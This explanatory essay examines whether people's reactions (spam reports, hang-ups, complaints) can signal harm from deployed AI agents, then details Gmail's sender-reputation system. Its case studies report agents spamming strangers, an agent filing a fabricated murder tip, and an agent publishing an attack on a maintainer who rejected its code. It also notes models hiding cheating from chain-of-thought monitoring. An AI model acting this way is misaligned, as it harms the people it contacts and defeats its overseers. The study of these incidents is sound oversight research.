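# Using the reactions of affected people as live harm signals for deployed AI agents

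## What does it mean to use people's reactions as a harm signal?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending email or placing calls, with little step-by-step human direction. Many of these actions reach people who never chose to deal with an agent. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that agents on a platform called iLands emailed journalists, lawyers and academics to sell them services nobody had asked for. People respond to such contact by hanging up, blocking the sender, unsubscribing, pressing the spam button, writing to the company or complaining in public. Any such response that someone can record is a reaction signal. Using reactions as a harm signal means collecting them while the agent is running and treating a rise in them as evidence that the agent is hurting people, so that someone can change the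 agent or switch it off early.

Mailbox providers and phone companies have for years judged human senders and callers by how recipients react. Whether this works for AI agents depends on how often people react when they are harmed and what share of all reactions are caused by harm.

### The people an agent reaches

The developer is the organisation that trains the model an agent runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change or stop it. Usage varies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also counts the people who build the software around the model as developers, and uses "deployer" for whoever runs the system and serves it to users.

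An affected person is anyone the agent's actions reach. Suppose a firm runs a sales agent that emails shopkeepers and falsely tells them that a rival's card terminal has failed a security test. The salesperson who instructs the agent is its user, the shopkeepers are people it contacts, and the rival's owner, who never received an email but is losing orders, is a bystander. The salesperson can correct the agent directly, and a shopkeeper can unsubscribe or report spam. The owner may well have lost the most, but has no email to unsubscribe from or report.

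Work on AI incidents uses a similarly broad definition of affected parties. The report form proposed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a field for affected parties, with users and non-users as examples. The coding guide in *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has categories for individuals, groups, organisations, whole societies and nature. Nature cannot complain, and a society can do so only through its members, so reactions can cover only part of that list.

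*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes its definition of harm from the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Annoyance is not on the list, so someone who hangs up on a lawful, polite, unwanted call has reacted without being harmed in this sense. Harm can also occur without a reaction, as when a shopkeeper believes the lie about the terminal and pays for a new one. A reaction signal is therefore a proxy for harm, meaning something measurable that is used in place of harm itself.

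### What each reaction costs and what an operator can learn from it

| Reaction | Cost to the person | What an operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hang-up | A second | The call was unwelcome just then, for any reason from harassment to a pan boiling over |
| Block | A few taps, and any later message worth having | The person wants no more contact; the reason stays unknown |
| Unsubscribe | A click or two, and some trust in the link | The person wants these messages to stop, perhaps after asking for them once |
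| Spam report | A click | The person thinks the message illegitimate, or just wants it gone |
| Survey answer | A minute, when the operator asks for it | An answer to the question asked, and usually to no other |
| Written complaint | Many minutes, and a search for an address | What happened, when, and with what result |
| Public protest | Hours, and often the person's own name | A full account that other people can confirm or dispute |

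Reactions that take more effort usually provide more information. Those that take little effort arrive in large numbers, which lets an operator compute a complaint rate, defined as complaints divided by the messages or contacts that could have drawn one. A letter may fully explain what went wrong, which a hang-up can't, but the people with the time and confidence to write one are not always those an agent hurts most. Surveys are an exception to the pattern because the operator starts the exchange and can reach people who would otherwise have stayed silent. People who block an agent usually produce no further reactions to it, so a falling count of reactions may mean only that the angriest people have left.

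People will take the trouble to post about a product that merely irritates them, so a reaction that takes effort doesn't guarantee a serious harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 social media posts from an 18-month period into a taxonomy of AI harms. The largest category was user frustration and dissatisfaction, with 259,820 posts. Psychological distress and emotional harm accounted for 82,024, and financial harm, scams and economic burdens for 65,094.

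### From harm to signal

A harm becomes a usable signal only if the affected person notices it, traces it to the agent, finds a way to report it and bothers to do so. The report must then reach someone who can act on it.

Affected people can find it hard to notice a harm. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period. If the agent is biased, each rejected candidate sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other. The pattern is visible only across many cases, which no candidate sees.

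To trace a harm, the affected person has to realise that an agent was involved and then find out whose it was. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and finds no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of them. Only seven publish the stable technical identifiers that let a website verify an agent's visits, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Even a capable victim can struggle to identify the source, as *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) shows with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attacking agent, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Nothing in the attack traffic linked the two companies, and the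 source became clear only when their investigations met.

Channels for reporting problems exist, but they are often meant for people other than those affected. Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties or vulnerability disclosure programmes at 18 of the 30 agents, but these mainly serve people who hunt for security flaws, and a pensioner whom an agent keeps phoning is unlikely to use one. Even where a suitable channel exists, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that people may not know about it or may find it too much trouble. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, the paper in which they make this point, proposes standing systems for collecting the public's reports about AI.

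The last step can fail even when the person has done everything right. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained on social media that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a reporting system by showing that many people had the same problem. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" in long conversations with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable response from OpenAI. They acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix than one bad update.

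The chance that a harmed person is heard is the product of the chances at each step:

P(heard | harmed) = P(notices) × P(traces | notices) × P(finds a channel | traces) × P(bothers | finds a channel) × P(report arrives | bothers)

Each factor is the probability that a harmed person completes a step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of harmed people notice the harm, 40% of those trace it to the agent, 50% of those find a channel for reporting it, 10% of those use the channel, and every report reaches the operator. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, so the operator hears from one harmed person in a hundred, even though at least 10% of the people who reach each step complete it.

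The product can never exceed its smallest factor. In the invented case, an operator could perfect every other step and still hear from only one harmed person in ten, because nine in ten do not bother to complain. Hang-ups and spam reports are much more common than letters because the button is on the message or call itself, so people don't need to know whose agent it was or look for an address. Setting the factors for those two steps to 1 raises the chance of being heard from 0.01 to 0.05. The gain applies only to harms that people recognise while the message is in front of them. The shopkeeper who learns a month later that the old terminal was fine still has to work out whose agent it was and find an address.

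Using conditional probabilities changes the result. Suppose half of all harms are obvious, and their victims notice with probability 0.9 and would bother to report with probability 0.19. The other half are subtle, and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, as before, and multiplying them gives 0.05. The true figure for these two steps is 0.086, because victims who notice are also more likely to bother reporting. More than 99% of the resulting reports concern obvious harms, so an operator who reads only the reports would conclude that subtle harms rarely occur.

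People whom the agent has not harmed also report, because they misclick, dislike the company, or find the spam button nearer than the unsubscribe link. These reports are false alarms, and harms that produce no report are missed harms. How the number of false alarms compares with the number of missed harms depends on the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that cause harm, whether or not anyone reports it. Suppose the agent in the invented case contacts 10,000 people and harms one in a hundred. The operator hears from one of the 100 harmed people, and the other 99 are missed harms. If one in 500 of the 9,900 unharmed people also reports, that adds about 20 false alarms. The operator then receives about 21 reports, one of which comes from a person the agent harmed.

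The reports still have value. The US authorities who run VAERS, the vaccine side-effect database, face the same mixture. Dai and colleagues explain that these authorities look for side effects reported more often than expected from a baseline, and don't treat any single report as proof. How well this works when reports are few and late is a separate statistical problem.

### Reactions and logs

The basic argument for listening to people's reactions is that they do not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages work, and the agent escalates them into harassment. The deployment looks like a success on the operator's dashboard because cancellations fall, but the people receiving the messages can see what is wrong.

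Using reactions as a signal also doesn't require listing the possible harms in advance. Dai and colleagues argue that reports reveal "unknown unknowns", failures that no evaluator thought to test for. In the GPT-4o episode, for example, ordinary users identified within days a problem that OpenAI had not found before release. Dai and colleagues also argue that people who have to live with a system deserve to have its builders take their objections seriously. This moral argument seems at least as strong for people who never agreed to deal with the system.

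The obvious alternative is automated reading of the agent's logs. These can include its instructions, tool calls, messages and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting). Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack this material, so a complaint may show that something happened but not why. Log monitoring can also allow earlier intervention. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that watch an agent's behaviour as it unfolds and halt it or call in a human, and it lists sending communications among the irreversible actions. A reaction to an email comes only after the email is sent, so at best it protects the next recipient.

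Logs can also reveal harms that nobody reacts to. On 18 July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved killing. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September. The detection delay, the time between the start of a harm and the moment a signal triggers a response, was 72 days, and Anthropic might still not know about the tip if it had relied on complaints.

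People who review logs mainly find the problems they look for, in the logs they think to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so a reviewer who believed the instructions would have mistaken a real break-in for an exercise.

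Few operators can search on that scale. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. Developers' view is often limited too, because a company that hosts a model records the calls made to it but not what the agent does with the answers. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model when its chain of thought discusses cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An agent cannot alter a stranger's complaint in this way, but it can influence whether the stranger sees anything to complain about.

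Complaints and logs are most useful when investigators use each to guide their search of the other. A complaint gives them a place and a time to search, and the log for that moment may show why the agent acted as it did. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link a complaint to a log when the victim does not know whose agent it was. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive string in something the agent will read, such as a reference code in a reply to its email. It then asks the company that hosts the model to search a narrow time window of its logs for that string, and the match identifies the account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade it. The method works only if the agent is still reading replies, and it cannot identify operators who run a model on their own machines.

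## What happened when AI agents contacted people who had not asked for it?

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, agents emailed strangers, filled in a police form, or submitted code to a project that does not accept it from AI agents. The first objection came within hours in one case, while nobody reacted for eleven weeks in another. The four are not a representative sample, because each became public only when a recipient had an audience or the company running the agent reported the incident, and a case with neither would have stayed unknown.

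### AI Village

Sage, a non-profit, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of AI agents pursue a shared goal for hours a day, each with its own computer and email account. In autumn 2025 the village's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, quotes Sage's blog post of 21 November, which reported that most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up information and that the agents had invented most of the addresses. Sage published the post without changing the agents' rules.

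On 22 December Sage gave the agents a new goal, to do random acts of kindness. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to the instruction reproduced in the project's own timeline, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest of the timeline, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the timeline, two of the agents sent 35 thank-you emails on the first day. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, but only one met Sage's rule, because they had received only one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business. To verify the acts, the agents had been checking their Sent folders, which showed only that the emails had gone out.

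At 18:43 UTC on 25 December, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, to thank him for his life's work. It had found his address in a public code commit. About four hours later, Pike posted a screenshot on Bluesky, with obscenities. Two other programmers replied to the agent directly. Dan Abramov asked it to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." About a day after the email to Pike, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Later that day he also barred them from posting code or comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

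The 300 autumn emails had caused no comparable trouble, mainly because most of them reached nobody. If the agents invented 60% of the addresses, only 120 emails arrived, and a complaint rate should be based on those 120. As a rough guide, the Christmas campaign drew three known complaints from 157 acts, or about 2% if each act counts as one email. At that rate, 120 emails would draw two or three complaints, with a 10% chance of drawing none. But charities and journalists hear from strangers every day and are probably slower to complain. If they complain a quarter as often, the chance of no complaints rises to 56%. A charity also could not easily tell that a polite enquiry was full of invented facts.

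The invented addresses could have been a warning sign, because an email to an address that doesn't exist normally produces an automatic failure notice. An operator can count those notices without waiting for a person to object.

People's reactions changed Sage's view of conduct it already knew about. Sage had written in November about its agents emailing strangers, but it had misjudged how much people would mind. Binksmith told Willison that the reception was "more negative than we would have predicted" and that Sage should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first began emailing organisations.

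The emails bore the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw angry people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Each email included AI Village's name and a statement that the sender was an AI system, so a recipient who looked could find the operator. The complaint might never have reached Sage if the emails had disclosed less or the recipient had been less famous.

### iLands

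The unsolicited sales emails that Koebler reported came from iLands, a platform where people set up agents that look for paid work to cover their own computing costs. Either the person who sets up an agent or the company that hosts it can stop it, so they share the operator's role.

The emails began weeks before anyone complained publicly. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen in the six weeks to 15 September 2026, so the earliest arrived around the start of August. On 11 September, the freelance writer Ernie Smith published *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) in Tedium, about receiving over a dozen in three days. The agents offered to do the kind of research Smith does for a living for about $25. Smith had asked the founder, Kaixin Tang, for comment and received none.

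Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who writes about AI consciousness, first noticed the emails on 9 September and told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 within a week. He also posted about them on X, where Tang apologised. Tang said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, and that iLands had added an unsubscribe option. The company was still considering rate limits, controls to stop contact, and a way to prevent several agents from approaching the same person. On 14 September, three days after the article was published and about six weeks after the first emails to Futurism, Smith added an update saying that the latest email included the unsubscribe link.

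Tang's explanation comes from the company itself, but it is plausible. Nearly all the emails to Sebo opened with a reference to his research. If many agents search the web for people who might care about an AI agent's situation, they will keep finding the same few names, even if nobody tells them to.

The difficulty for anyone monitoring the agents is that a recipient and an agent's owner add up the same emails differently. Let n(a, r) be the number of emails that agent a sends to recipient r in a week. Then:

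emails sent by agent a = sum of n(a, r) over all recipients r

burden on recipient r = sum of n(a, r) over all agents a

If each of Sebo's 40 emails came from a different agent, then n(a, Sebo) = 1 for every agent, and each one looks restrained. A rule that no agent may email the same person twice in a week would have allowed all 40. Sebo's burden is still 40 × 1 = 40 emails a week, or nearly six a day. If each email takes a minute to read and dismiss, together they take 40 minutes of his week, though each agent accounts for only one.

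The number of emails an agent sends also doesn't show how many each recipient gets from all agents combined. If 700 agents each email ten people a week, they send 7,000 emails in total. If the recipients are 7,000 different people, each gets one. If the agents all choose from the same 175 well-known researchers and journalists, each recipient gets an average of 40. In both cases, each agent's log shows ten emails to ten people.

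Complaints do reflect the difference, but they can point to the wrong agent. Suppose a recipient tolerates emails from 39 agents and reports the fortieth. That agent did exactly what the other 39 did, but it is the only one with a complaint on its record, and shutting it down would remove only one fortieth of the burden. The complaint is useful only to someone who can add up everything the recipient received, which on iLands means the platform and not the person who set up the agent.

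A cap on how many emails each agent can send does prevent a different nuisance, bursts of messages from a single agent. The blog AI Weirdness describes an AI agent that sent the blogger six emails within a minute.

Koebler confirmed that the unsubscribe link iLands added lets recipients refuse either a single message or all iLands email. If the link had covered one agent at a time, Sebo would have had to opt out 40 times. But recipients can use the link only after the first email arrives, and it stops email only from iLands. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a software founder who heard from two agents, one on iLands and one representing a different company. Stopping both would take something like a stop-contact list that platforms share.

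An iLands agent sent Kgomo a well-informed email, in which it disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo worries that such courtesy makes the total burden on recipients worse, because a relevant message takes longer to dismiss than an obviously useless one. If so, a platform could improve its emails and receive fewer complaints per email, yet still take up more of people's time.

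Public complaints continued after the link appeared. On 21 September, Codega (2026) complained in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* about an email received on 11 September, before Smith reported seeing the link. An operator who sorted complaints by when they arrived would have counted this one against the new system, although it concerned the old one.

iLands' agents last appear in this story on 12 October, when one of them, favour_ilands (2026), fact-checked Smith's article in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. It disclosed at the end that it was an iLands agent. It confirmed the apology and the link, but pointed out that the article gives three different counts: half a dozen emails in two days, over a dozen in three days, and a batch of screenshots from the past three hours. The objection is fair. Recipients' counts are rough, and as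 Kgomo notes, measuring the scale would take delivery records. Without the total number of emails, outsiders can't calculate a complaint rate. The agent then invited readers to email it claims to check, so it was still looking for tasks, but this time through a public post.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website, but no recipient read it, so none complained. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, which says the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing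 someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip in its logs, and the police did not look for it until the company called them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that call to 7 October, 81 days after the submission on 18 July. The police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

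The people with the most at stake were the detectives, the victim's family and anyone whom the false sighting might have brought under suspicion. By protecting all of them, the spam filter also removed the only chance of a reaction.

Even if the tip had reached the police, their reaction might have been of little use as a harm signal. The tip asked them to get in touch if the information was relevant. A detective who tried would eventually have found that the witness did not exist, but would probably have blamed a human hoaxer. Nothing in the message pointed to Anthropic, so the police would have had little reason to complain to the company.

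Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the tip with other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The impact in Philadelphia was minimal because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their complaint reached Anthropic quickly, but it came in response to the company's disclosure, so it could not have helped detect the tip. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and Anderson reports that it is also changing how it trains its models.

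### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would make some of the code run slightly faster, and he rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and that he had written up this task as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to use anyway.

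The rejection was a nearly ideal reaction signal because it was quick, gave a reason, and appeared in the same thread as the conduct it objected to. But it went to the agent. On 11 February the agent published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name as a gatekeeper. Willison (2026) reports in a short note, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post.

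Shambaugh wrote publicly about the incident, and several news outlets covered it. In his second post, he noted that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed it. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a later post, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh relayed the operator's explanation that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for those six days.

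It is uncertain whether a person ordered the attack. AI Weirdness reports that the operator denied directing it. Before that denial, Shambaugh had said that someone might have told the agent to retaliate, or that the behaviour might have come from its "soul" document, a file that describes the agent's personality and that the agent can rewrite. The default version encourages agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and such an agent might treat a rejection as an obstacle to overcome.

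Readers disagree about the file the operator released. LuminosAI's *Inside the Incident, Episode 4* (2026), from a company that sells AI oversight tools, stresses the file's description of the agent as "a scientific programming God" and its instruction not to soften its language. AI Weirdness finds the same file not obviously hostile. Both the file and the denial come from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their own part, so neither is conclusive. Under either explanation, an agent that receives a complaint directly can act against the person who made it, which matters to operators deciding where to send complaints.

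The attack also affected the reactions of people who were not involved. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Readers who came through his own account or the full GitHub thread were less likely to take its side. The main attraction of reaction signals, as described in Section 1, is that they are independent of the agent's own account. Shambaugh's reaction was independent because he knew what he had done and why, but the reaction of a stranger who first read the agent's version of events was not. An operator who judged the episode by counting public comments would have included comments from people the agent had persuaded.

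Complaints also went straight to the agents in AI Village, with a much better result. According to AI Digest, the agents took the messages from Abramov and van Rossum as proof that their emails were unwelcome, and they stopped their campaigns. But Binksmith was changing their instructions at the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether the complaints alone would have stopped them. In MJ Rathbun's case, no operator stepped in during those first days.

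The table measures each delay from the start of the conduct where the date is known, and otherwise from the earliest date on record.

| Case | What affected people did | Did it reach the operator? | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, autumn 2025 | No widely reported protest | Sage already knew about the emails | Five weeks from Sage's blog post to a new rule | Nothing until December |
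| AI Village, Christmas 2025 | Pike protested in public; two others wrote to the agent | Yes | Four days from the first email, one from Pike's | Ban on unsolicited email, then on GitHub posts |
| iLands, 2026 | Posted and published complaints | Yes, and the founder apologised | About six weeks | Unsubscribe link; other limits under review |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Nothing, because nobody read it | No reaction existed; Anthropic found the tip in its logs | 72 days to discovery, 81 until police knew | No live internet in internal evaluations |
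| Shambaugh, 2026 | Rejected the code, then wrote about the attack | The rejection reached the agent; when the operator learned of it is unknown | Six days from the attack until the operator came forward | The operator explained the set-up anonymously |

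## How does email turn spam complaints into a sender's reputation?

When strangers complained about AI Village and iLands, nothing changed until someone at the company read the complaints and acted on them. Mailbox providers, the companies that run people's inboxes, automated this step about twenty years ago. Gmail, for example, keeps a running estimate of how welcome each sender's mail is, called the sender's reputation, and uses it to decide whether to deliver, filter or reject that sender's later mail. Clicks on "Report spam" are one of the main inputs to this estimate.

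### What a click on "Report spam" sets off

If the sales agent from Section 1 emails a shopkeeper's Gmail address and the shopkeeper clicks "Report spam", Gmail has to work out which sender the report is about. A sender can type anything in the "From" line, so Gmail relies on three checks. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, which Gmail checks against a key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC then requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from every sender, and all three from bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. The report therefore counts against the firm's domain, whatever name the agent put on the email.

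Gmail counts the report toward the domain's spam rate for that day, which is Gmail's version of a complaint rate. One report hardly changes a large sender's rate, but according to Google, the sender's later messages to this shopkeeper will go to spam. If many other shopkeepers also report the agent, the domain's reputation falls, and Gmail becomes more likely to filter the firm's mail to everyone, including people who have never heard of the firm.

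Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, the guide to a free service that shows senders how Gmail treats their mail, lists four reputation bands. Gmail rarely filters mail from a domain rated "high". Most mail from a "medium" domain gets through unless the domain suddenly sends more spam. Mail from a "low" domain will probably go to spam, and Gmail filters or rejects nearly everything from a "bad" one.

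Google is leaving these bands out of the new version of the service. It explains in *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* that most senders could not act on the bands, that they were slow to show a change in behaviour, and that reputation is only one of many things that affect delivery. The new version gives a verdict in words. Iverson (2026), who advises senders on email delivery, lists the possible verdicts, including ones for mail that people want, mail they don't want, and mail that draws almost no response.

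### How Gmail first calculated reputation

The method goes back to *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006). According to the summary in *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), Gmail gave each domain a score from 0% (all spam) to 100% (no spam), based on how its filter had classified the domain's past messages and how often users had clicked "Report spam" or "Not spam". Mail from domains below a lower cut-off, such as 5%, went straight to spam, and mail from domains above an upper cut-off, such as 80%, went straight to the inbox. Gmail ran a further statistical filter only on mail from domains in between.

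Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes a passage from the paper in which spammy domains have scores clustered around zero and most others score between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2. Few domains were in between, and many of those belonged to legitimate bulk senders with careless habits.

One simple way to turn such counts into a percentage is to give every click and every filter verdict the same weight. This is an illustration, and Taylor's own formula may weight them differently:

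reputation = 100 × (N − r + u) / (N + S)

Here N is the number of messages the filter let through, S the number it classified as spam, r the number of spam reports on messages it let through, and u the number of "Not spam" clicks on messages it had classified as spam. Suppose a domain sends 10,000 messages. The filter lets 9,500 through and classifies 500 as spam. Users report 60 of the delivered messages and click "Not spam" on 10 of the others. The reputation is 100 × (9,500 − 60 + 10) / 10,000 = 94.5%. Without any reports or "Not spam" clicks, it would have been 95%.

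So 60 complaints lower the domain's score by only about half a point, even though that complaint rate would get a bulk sender into trouble at Gmail today. With equal weights, the thousands who did nothing far outweigh the few who complained. Complaints can have a large effect only if the provider weights them more heavily or uses them to retrain the filter. Gmail does retrain its filters on them. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls user feedback "key" and explains that the filters learn from what users do. If the filter learns from those 60 reports and stops 3,000 of the domain's next 10,000 messages, the score for that batch drops to about 70%, and the domain's mail no longer goes to the inbox automatically.

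This arrangement is partly circular, because the filter's spam verdicts lower a domain's reputation and a low reputation leads to more spam verdicts. According to the passage that Buchheit quotes, users who disagreed with a score of zero would click "Not spam" and the score would rise. But *The War Against Spam*, a later account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, acknowledges that many users rarely look in their spam folder. Under the formula above, a domain whose 10,000 messages all went to spam would need 500 "Not spam" clicks to reach 5%. If only one recipient in fifty opens the folder, 200 people see the message, and even if all of them click "Not spam", the score is 2%. A reputation near zero is therefore weaker evidence of what recipients think than a reputation of 98%, because at 98% thousands of people see the domain's mail and could report it as spam.

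In email, too, a lack of complaints is ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues point out that many users rarely or never click "Report spam". If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a filter that treats every unreported message as legitimate would train on mostly mislabeled examples of it. Gmail reduced this problem by using several rules of thumb to choose its training messages.

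The early system also could not authenticate 26% of legitimate mail or about 60% of spam, and Metro noticed that the paper did not explain what happened to those messages. Gmail's current authentication rules close much of that gap. Long (2019), a Google engineer, reported in a mailing-list post, *A Zero Spam Mail System*, that Gmail had become faster and tracked the reputation of many more features of a message, but that Taylor would still recognise the design.

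### What happens at 0.1% and 0.3%

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep their spam rate below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. If 5,000 of a sender's messages reach recipients' inboxes in a day, those limits are 5 and 15 spam reports.

| Daily spam rate at Gmail | What follows for a bulk sender |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Nothing; Google wants senders to stay here |
| Above 0.1% | A warning in Postmaster Tools and worse delivery to the inbox |
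| 0.3% or higher | A stronger effect on delivery and, above 0.3%, no help from Google with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row |

The warning at 0.1% is recent. emailexpert's *Gmail’s 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target* explains that many senders had treated rates between 0.1% and 0.3% as acceptable. The article says Gmail starts to reject mail or send it to spam at 0.3%, but Google's FAQ lists the loss of Google's help as the penalty for exceeding that rate. Since November 2025, Google has been tightening enforcement by temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks its rules. The FAQ ties those rejections to technical faults such as failed authentication, missing domain records, unencrypted connections and malformed messages.

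Complaints can still lead to rejection, but more slowly, by lowering the sender's reputation to "bad". An operator whose agent's emails pass every authentication check but have a spam rate of 0.4% should therefore expect them to go to spam folders at first, with no error message to signal a problem.

Google and Yahoo announced their requirements for bulk senders together. Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"* reports that they set a complaint ceiling of 0.3% and planned to enforce it from February 2024, but postponed the deadline because companies that send mail for others needed more time. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live.com. Microsoft's rules require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day, according to *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a checklist from a company that sells delivery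 checks. Microsoft first sends non-compliant mail to the junk folder and later blocks it.

Palisade's *What is a Domain Reputation?* describes a Microsoft service that shows senders the complaint rate and the number of messages that hit spam traps for each sending IP address. A spam trap is an address that no real person uses, set up to catch senders who guess, buy or scrape addresses. Spam traps work even if nobody complains, so they might have exposed AI Village's invented addresses.

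### Which messages count in the spam rate?

Suppose an agent sends 100,000 messages to Gmail users. Gmail puts 60,000 in the inbox and 40,000 in the spam folder, and 120 people click "Report spam". The complaint rate is 120 / 100,000 = 0.12% if the operator divides by all messages sent, but 120 / 60,000 = 0.2% if the operator divides by only those that reached the inbox.

Google's Postmaster Tools guide defines the spam rate as the percentage of messages reaching the inboxes of "engaged" recipients that those recipients mark as spam. The guide does not define "engaged", but counting only engaged recipients can only shrink the denominator. If 40,000 of the 60,000 inbox recipients count as engaged and all 120 reports came from them, the rate is 0.3%, which is the limit. An operator that calculates the rate from its own delivery logs will usually get a lower figure than Gmail does, because those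 logs record that Gmail accepted a message but not which folder it went to.

Even Google's figure can make a sender look better than it is. According to the guide, the rate may seem low when Gmail sends much of a sender's mail to spam, because fewer messages reach the inbox. People seldom report messages that are already in the spam folder, so there are fewer possible complaints. But the rate's denominator also counts only inbox mail, so diverting messages to spam doesn't by itself lower the rate. Suppose 400 people would complain if all 100,000 messages reached the inbox, a rate of 0.4%. If Gmail diverted 40,000 messages at random, it would remove 160 of those complaints, and the remaining 240 out of 60,000 would still be 0.4%.

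Gmail, however, diverts mail selectively. It keeps a sender's messages out of the inboxes of people who have reported that sender before, and tries to do the same for others who would not want them. If the 40,000 diverted messages would have drawn 280 of the 400 complaints, the messages that reach the inbox draw the other 120, and the spam rate is 0.2%. The filter has halved the rate even though the agent is behaving the same way. When Gmail filters nearly everything, the rate can drop to zero or disappear from the dashboard. Google's troubleshooting advice covers both cases, as well as senders who have a low spam rate but a poor reputation.

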